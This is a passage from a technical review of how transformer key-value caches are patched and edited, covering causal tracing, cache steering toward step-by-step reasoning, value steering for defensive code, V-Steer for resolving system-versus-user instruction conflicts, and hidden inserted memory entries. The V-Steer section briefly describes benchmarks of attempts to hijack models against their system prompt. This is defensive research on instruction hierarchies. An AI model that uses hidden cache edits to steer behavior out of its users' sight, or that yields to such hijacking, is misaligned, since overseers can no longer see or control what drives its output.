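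To study how a cache entry is written, an experimenter can measure the effect of earlier components on the entry itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, did the equivalent for an internal feature in Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues "1, 2, 3" with "4". A published circuit for this behavior contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no components that explained the feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature's activation instead of on the model's answer, and found detectors for particular numbers, which fed detectors for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

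An experimenter who traces the reading and the writing in such a circuit separately still has to test the whole path, because a head can change a stored value that the answer depends on without changing the answer. Suppose the head changes the value from 3 to 5, and a later layer checks only whether the value is positive. Setting the value to −1 would change the answer, but changing it from 3 to 5 does not.

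### Redundant copies and artificial effects

A single patch can fail to reveal a real cause when another route carries the same information. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the 32 heads at the colon from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter in 88% of cases, because information about the letter had also reached the tokens between the shape's name and the colon. Blocking both routes reduced correct answers to 2.6%.

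When two cache entries hold the same information, whether patching one of them reveals a redundant cause depends on whether the experimenter damages it in a normal run or restores it in a run where both are damaged.

| What later layers need | Damage one entry | Restore one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Either entry | no effect | full effect |
| Both entries | full effect | no effect |

Causal tracing restores vectors, so it can find copies of information that are each sufficient but miss information that works only in combination. Attention blocking removes access, so it can miss copies that are each sufficient. A transplant between two ordinary prompts is harder to interpret because the unchanged entries still support the original answer.

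A null result from one patch shows only that replacing that value at that token and layer, with everything else unchanged, did not change the answer. To argue that the component plays no part, the experimenter would also have to patch it and its plausible copies at the same time, and try both damaging and restoring it.

Positive results can mislead too, because an inserted state may use a path that ordinary runs never use. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, h - 10)$, and $h$ stays between 0 and 3 in normal text, so the neuron always outputs 0. Adding 20 to $h$ makes it output at least 10, which could change the model's answer, but this doesn't show how the model normally produces that answer. Quirke cites a 2023 study by Makelov and colleagues that found a real case of this problem, where patching a few directions changed the output through a normally dormant path.

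The function vector in Qwen raises the same concern. It was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the prompts, and a vector for a different task worked at least as well. The neuron that changed 17 to 15 was a milder case. A small change to it altered the answer, but its natural variation explained almost none of the model's choices.

Even the successful edit to the stored bit may have used a different route from the normal one. Blocking the layer 22 connection removed nearly all of the edit's effect, but Shih and colleagues report that the model's predictions without the edit stayed about 80% correct. This suggests that the model can normally get the bit another way, perhaps from entries below layer 12, which the edit did not change.

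## Changing cached keys and values directly

Editing the current token leaves old cache entries unchanged, but an experimenter with access to the cache can overwrite them. In principle, this allows control that a constant edit to the current token does not. In the earlier example of a document and two questions, no constant added to the query could swap the two answers. Exchanging the two cached values swaps both, because each question's query still matches the same key but now retrieves the other value. This takes one edit, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which question will come. Most cache edits that researchers have tried target simpler behaviors, such as writing style, where it's less clear that the cache offers any advantage.

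### One edit that starts step-by-step reasoning

Belitsky and colleagues used a cache edit to make models reason in writing before they answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts, each with a few solved examples followed by a new question. In one prompt of each pair, the examples include reasoning written by GPT-4o. In the other, they give only the answers.
2. Run the model on both prompts, record the key and value of the last prompt token at every layer, and average the differences over all $N$ pairs.
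3. At test time, run prefill on a new question as usual.
4. Add the averaged differences to the key and value of one prompt token at every layer, then generate the answer without further edits.

With a plus for the prompts that include reasoning and a minus for those that don't, the vectors for layer $\ell$ are

$$S_\ell^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum (k_\ell^{+} - k_\ell^{-}), \qquad S_\ell^v = \frac{1}{N}\sum (v_\ell^{+} - v_\ell^{-})$$

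The edit then follows the update formulas given earlier, with separate strengths $c^k$ for keys and $c^v$ for values.

The edit worked best at the same kind of token that had supplied the vectors, usually the last template token before the answer. But the model produces the first word of the answer while processing that token, before anyone can edit the token's cache entries. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a newline, to the end of the prompt. The model reads the edited entries when it processes the newline, so the edit can affect even the first word.

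They tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models, calculated from their results when each model picks the most likely token at each step. In the second column, the prompt also includes "Let's think step by step."

| Benchmark | No steering (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | Activation steering (%) | Cache steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
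| ARC-Challenge (science) | 59.9 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 56.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 65.9 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 49.1 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 49.1 |

Cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs, usually by less than three points. The gains were larger on Llama-3.1-70B, where accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 66.2% to 73.6%. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 40.4% to 45.0%, but the step-by-step prompt did equally well there.

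The edit changed the length of the answers far more than their accuracy. The average reply grew from 156 to 297 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and from 74 to 294 in SmolLM2-360M. Belitsky and colleagues set out to induce written reasoning, but they give no average reply lengths for activation steering, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method induces it better.

They also made vectors for five styles of reasoning and tried each on 20 questions with SmolLM2-360M. For numbered steps, chains of cause and effect, and analogies, 90% to 95% of replies had the intended form. A format that states a strategy before carrying it out succeeded in 35% of cases, and half of those replies got stuck repeating "Strategy:". A format with bracketed premises succeeded in 15%.

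Some of the effect may come from the opening words, because the analogical replies all began with "Just like" and a reply that begins this way tends to continue in the same style. Mishra and colleagues got a large change in behavior by forcing a single word. Comparing these replies with replies from an unedited cache that are forced to start with the same words would show how much the edited entries contribute after the first few tokens.

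Belitsky and colleagues argue that activation steering is unstable because each addition passes into higher layers and later tokens, while edits to stored entries don't feed into one another. This is true at the edited token, which the model never processes again. But a new token attends to the edited entry at layer 1, and the result passes up to layer 2, where the token attends to another edited entry, so the effects can still build up. The repeated "Strategy:" looks like ordinary oversteering, as Belitsky and colleagues also suggest.

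Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without the cache edit, and about 15 with activation steering. Adding one vector takes very little arithmetic, so the software that adds it probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Why keys are harder to edit than values

Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by rotating queries and keys but not values. If $\bar k_j$ is a token's key before rotation, the cache stores $R_j \bar k_j$, where the angle of the rotation $R_j$ grows with the position $j$. The score between a query and a key therefore depends on how far apart they are.

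Suppose each key has two numbers and the model rotates it by 90° per position. A token whose key is (1, 0) before rotation is stored as (1, 0) at position 0 and as (0, 1) at position 1. Subtracting the second stored key from the first gives (1, −1), although the token's content is the same at both positions. The difference between the corresponding values would be zero.

Moving a vector to another position causes a similar error. Suppose an experimenter finds a real difference of (1, 0) at position 0 and adds it to a stored key at position 2, where the rotation is 180°. This is equivalent to adding (−1, 0) to the unrotated key, the opposite of what the experimenter wanted. Real models rotate many pairs of numbers at different speeds, so a change of position points the fast pairs in the wrong direction and hardly affects the slow ones.

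An experimenter who knows the positions can avoid this by removing the rotation, adding the vector and rotating again:

$$k_j^{*} = R_j\,(R_j^{-1} k_j + S)$$

Keys can therefore be edited despite the rotation, but this requires care. Keys are also sensitive because an entry's attention weight depends exponentially on its score. A key edit that adds 3 to the score multiplies the unnormalized weight by $e^3$, or about 20, and an edit twice as large multiplies it by about 400, whereas doubling a value edit only doubles its contribution.

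In a test of Belitsky and colleagues' method on Llama-3.2-1B, the best strengths were about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values, and leaving the keys unchanged made little difference to accuracy.

### Stored values and careful code

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) first edited both keys and values, and only 27% of outputs remained coherent at a strength of 1. Pustovit attributes this to the rotation. That would explain the failure only if the procedure mixed entries from different positions, because entries from the same position share a rotation and can be added safely. The exponential effect of keys may also have contributed.

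Pustovit then left the keys alone. The vectors came from 30 pairs of code examples with the same structure and variable names, where one example checks its inputs and handles errors and the other does neither. With $V$ for the cached values, the edit is

$$V^{*} = V + \alpha\,(V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{bad}})$$

The test consisted of 15 coding tasks. An automatic check counted defensive patterns in the code to give a score from 0 to 9. Coherence was the share of outputs with valid syntax.

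| Strength $\alpha$ | Qwen3-8B score | Coherent (%) | Llama-3.1-8B score | Coherent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100 | 1.47 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 100 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 100 | 2.47 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 100 | 2.33 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.93 | 100 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 27 |

Putting the examples in the prompt as text gave scores of 3.67 and 3.80. Pustovit describes value steering as about half as strong, which is right for the raw scores. On both models, however, its gain over the unsteered model was 43% of the gain from text.

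Editing only the middle third of the layers produced most of the effect, with scores of 1.93 on Qwen, the same as editing every layer, and 2.27 on Llama. Editing only the last third gave 0.67 and 1.47, almost exactly the unsteered scores. This fits the finding by Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues that models hardly need the prompt's content in their top layers.

The scores are noisy because there were only fifteen tasks. In Pustovit's experiment combining defensive coding with a second direction for documentation, the defensive direction alone scored 1.27 on Qwen at strength 2, compared with 1.93 in the main test. The two directions together scored 1.67 for defensive coding, so they did not cancel each other.

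Another test measured how much value edits interfere with the use of other information in the cache. Qwen answered 200 questions from cached paragraphs while a value edit pushed it toward formal, detailed answers. Accuracy stayed at about 73% up to an edit strength of 0.7, then fell to 67% at 1 and 40.5% at 2. Supplying both the paragraphs and the style instruction as text gave 77.5% accuracy and a higher formality score than the edit did at 0.7. Pustovit did not compare value steering with residual stream steering in any of these tests.

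### Strengthening one instruction and weakening another

Scaling the values already in the cache requires no steering vector. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* to resolve conflicts between instructions. For example, a system prompt might tell the model to answer in English while the user asks for French. Developers usually want the model to follow the system prompt, but models often follow the user.

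Their method, V-Steer, first runs prefill and finds the token the model would write next. For each attention head, it then calculates how much each instruction contributes directly to that token's logit. A position $t$ contributes

$$c_t = r \cdot W_O\, a_t v_t$$

where $r$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and $a_t$ is the attention weight. V-Steer selects the heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the system's. In those heads it multiplies the cached values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. Decoding then proceeds normally.

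Suppose a selected head has an attention weight of 0.2 on the system instruction and 0.6 on the user's. After the edit scales their cached values, the instructions contribute as if their weights were 0.7 and 0.15. The actual attention weights haven't changed, and the effective weights no longer have to sum to one. The model uses the scaled values at every later step, so the edit doesn't need to be repeated.

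Zeng and colleagues first tested V-Steer on Control Illusion, a benchmark with directly contradictory instructions. V-Steer raised the rate at which models followed the system instruction from 4–18% to 70–92%. An emphatic reminder in the system prompt reached at most 32%, and changing the attention weights directly reached 58–79%.

IHEval is a broader benchmark that also covers conversation history and tool outputs. The table compares V-Steer to a reminder in the prompt and to HieraCRO, which trains the model to respect the hierarchy.

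| Model | No steering | Reminder | Training | V-Steer | V-Steer and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 14.4 | 46.5 | 38.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 14.8 | 41.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 25.4 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 40.7 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 65.6 |

These are large effects for an edit that adds about 1% to the time per token. The choice of heads mattered. On one version of Control Illusion, steering the selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised compliance from 6.8% to 83.5%, while steering only the heads that V-Steer had rejected resulted in 5.4% compliance. Steering all heads worked about as well as steering the selected ones but raised the rate of repetitive, broken output from 0.02% to 0.29%.

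V-Steer requires knowing which tokens belong to which instruction. An automatic method for finding them reached 34% on the same version of the benchmark. Treating the whole system message and the whole user message as the two instructions reached 83%, but it also weakens the user's question. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Multiplying the user message's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25 gave 64.2% accuracy on MMLU and 61% compliance.

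Very strong edits also made the scores misleading. Some attempts to hijack the model failed only because it had stopped writing coherent text, and the benchmark counted these as successes for the system prompt.

### Inserting entries computed from text

An experimenter can also leave the existing entries alone and add new ones. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to give the model a reminder, such as a description of a personality, without putting it in the visible text. The model processes the reminder in a separate run. The system stores the keys and values of the reminder's tokens at selected layers and lets chosen attention heads read them alongside the conversation.

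The system stores the keys before rotation and by default treats each entry as if it were at the current token's position. It uses a short calibration run to pick the heads whose queries match the reminder most strongly. Adding entries to only some layers saves memory. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, using five of the 48 layers takes 5/48 of the space that the same number of prompt tokens would need.

Liu and colleagues compared this with a prompt and with contrastive activation addition, the same kind of residual stream steering that Belitsky and colleagues used. In the first four rows of the table, the score is the change in the intended personality trait minus the average change in the other traits. In the last two rows, the user asks for a new style partway through a conversation, and the score is the strength of the new style minus the strength of the old one.

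| Test | Model | Prompt | Residual steering | Inserted entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.775 |
| Personality questionnaire | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.355 | 0.115 | 0.270 |
| Personality in written replies | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.524 | −0.874 | −0.602 |
| Personality in written replies | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.260 | −0.926 | 0.440 |
| Change of style | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.178 | 1.554 | 1.516 |
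| Change of style | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.438 | 0.526 | 0.816 |

For written replies, the unsteered models scored −0.98 and −0.81, so residual steering did slightly worse than no steering on Qwen. In the style test, Liu and colleagues updated the inserted cache entries when the user asked for the change but left the prompt unchanged, which favors the cache method. When they also replaced the prompt, the new prompt did better than the inserted entries on the change from dismissive to anxious at two of three conversation lengths.

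The inserted entries often made replies worse. On Qwen, judges rated reply quality after a change of style at 7.75 out of 10 with inserted entries and 8.44 with residual steering. In the longest conversations that changed from dismissive to anxious, both methods produced the new style about equally well (2.48 and 2.52), but quality was 3.98 with inserted entries and 7.42 with residual steering. On Llama, residual steering was slightly better on both style and quality.

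Liu and colleagues also stored problem-solving advice, distilled from a few worked examples, in the cache. On university physics problems, Qwen scored 73.9% without advice, 75.4% with the advice in the prompt and 76.9% with it in the cache. On applied mathematics, it scored highest with the advice in the prompt, at 67.3%, compared with 63.8% with it in the cache and 60.8% without advice. They did not try residual steering on these tasks because they considered a single vector unsuitable for such long instructions.

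### What an added entry leaves unchanged

Within one layer, new entries cannot change the ratios among the attention weights on the old ones. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived this limit for prefix-tuning, which learns the added keys and values from examples of a task.

For a given query, let $e_j$ be the exponential of its score with content token $j$, and let $Z$ be the sum of these over all content tokens. The attention weights are $a_j = e_j / Z$. Adding one entry whose exponential score is $e_s$ changes them to

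$$a_j' = \frac{e_j}{Z + e_s} = (1 - p)\,a_j, \qquad p = \frac{e_s}{Z + e_s}$$

where $p$ is the weight on the new entry. Every content weight shrinks by the same factor. If $v_s$ is the new entry's value and $o$ was the weighted sum of values before, the new sum is

$$o' = (1 - p)\,o + p\,v_s$$

If three content tokens have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prefix draws half of the attention, their weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The model still attends to the first token twice as much as to the second. The prefix can only mix in $v_s$.

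Petrov and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Its attention head attends to the smallest numbers first. After full fine-tuning, the head attended to the largest first and the model sorted in descending order. A learned prefix did not produce descending order, because the head kept attending to the smallest numbers.

A longer prefix can mix in different values for different queries. Petrov and colleagues found that the attention given to each position in a trained prefix stayed nearly constant across inputs, so the mix varied little in practice. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) adds that a prefix tends to lose influence as the input gets longer, since more tokens compete with it for attention.

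Replacing or scaling content entries avoids the limit. Suppose an edit to the second token's key adds 2 to its score. Its unnormalized weight grows by a factor of 7.4, and the normalized weights become 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03, so the second token now gets the most attention. V-Steer similarly changed the effective weights of the two instructions from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.15 by editing values. The edit by Belitsky and colleagues changes only one token, so the ratios among the other tokens stay the same within a layer, as they do with a prefix.

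The limit applies within a single layer when the query and the content's cached entries stay the same. A prefix at a lower layer changes the residual stream of every token that attends to it, and therefore those tokens' queries, keys and values in higher layers. If the prefix is in place before prefill, the content's cached entries change too, whereas entries inserted after prefill affect only later tokens.

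Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, and they bound the prefix length needed for a given precision. This is consistent with the earlier result because, with enough prefix entries, each query can retrieve a suitable value from the prefix. The prefix then works as a lookup table that replaces what the head would have read from the content.

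We can infer little about models in use from the proof. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) points out that it constructs a suitable prefix but gives no method for learning one. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) notes that results of this kind rely on particular model weights, which training may never produce.

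In an example from *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a model trained to predict the tosses of coins with every possible bias had to adapt to coins with only two possible biases. Trained prefix vectors added to the input improved its predictions but could not make them optimal, while some methods that changed the weights could.

### The missing matched comparison

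No study described here shows a cache edit controlling a behavior that well-tuned residual steering fails to control under matched conditions. Neither Pustovit nor Zeng and colleagues tested residual steering. Experiments that exchanged caches between models, or replaced the cache entries after a changed field, showed that the cache can determine behavior, but they did not make this comparison either.

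Belitsky and colleagues searched for good residual settings by trying three strengths at three to seven middle layers per model. They steered one layer at a time, and only at the generated tokens. The cache edit covered every layer and had separate strengths for keys and values. For the cache edit, they also tuned the number of example pairs and the number of solved questions in each prompt, but they fixed both for residual steering. The number of layers alone could matter a great deal, as it did for Heyman and Vandeputte's constant vectors.

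The closest result to a positive case comes from a test by Liu and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. They tried to make the model dismissive after it had read a long passage in the opposite style. The style's persistence, scored from 1 to 10, was 1.0 without steering, 1.0 to 1.2 with residual steering and 3.6 to 4.1 with inserted cache entries. A prompt did much better, at 7.6 to 8.5.

But Liu and colleagues used residual steering at layer 14 with a strength of 2 for every trait. Conversation quality was roughly 8.7, about the same as without steering, which suggests that they could have raised the strength considerably. Quality fell to between 4.1 and 4.5 with the inserted entries. Part of that drop may reflect how judges rate dismissive replies, because quality also fell with the prompt.

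A matched test would build both edits from the same examples, allow both the same layers and the same amount of tuning, and compare them at strengths that leave the text equally coherent. It should also include a residual stream edit at the earlier token whose cache entries the cache edit changes. The choice of behavior matters as much as these settings. A constant vector can often produce a general style, so testing style is unlikely to reveal an advantage of cache edits. Swapping two stored answers would be a better test, because one edit would have to change the answers to two questions in opposite directions.
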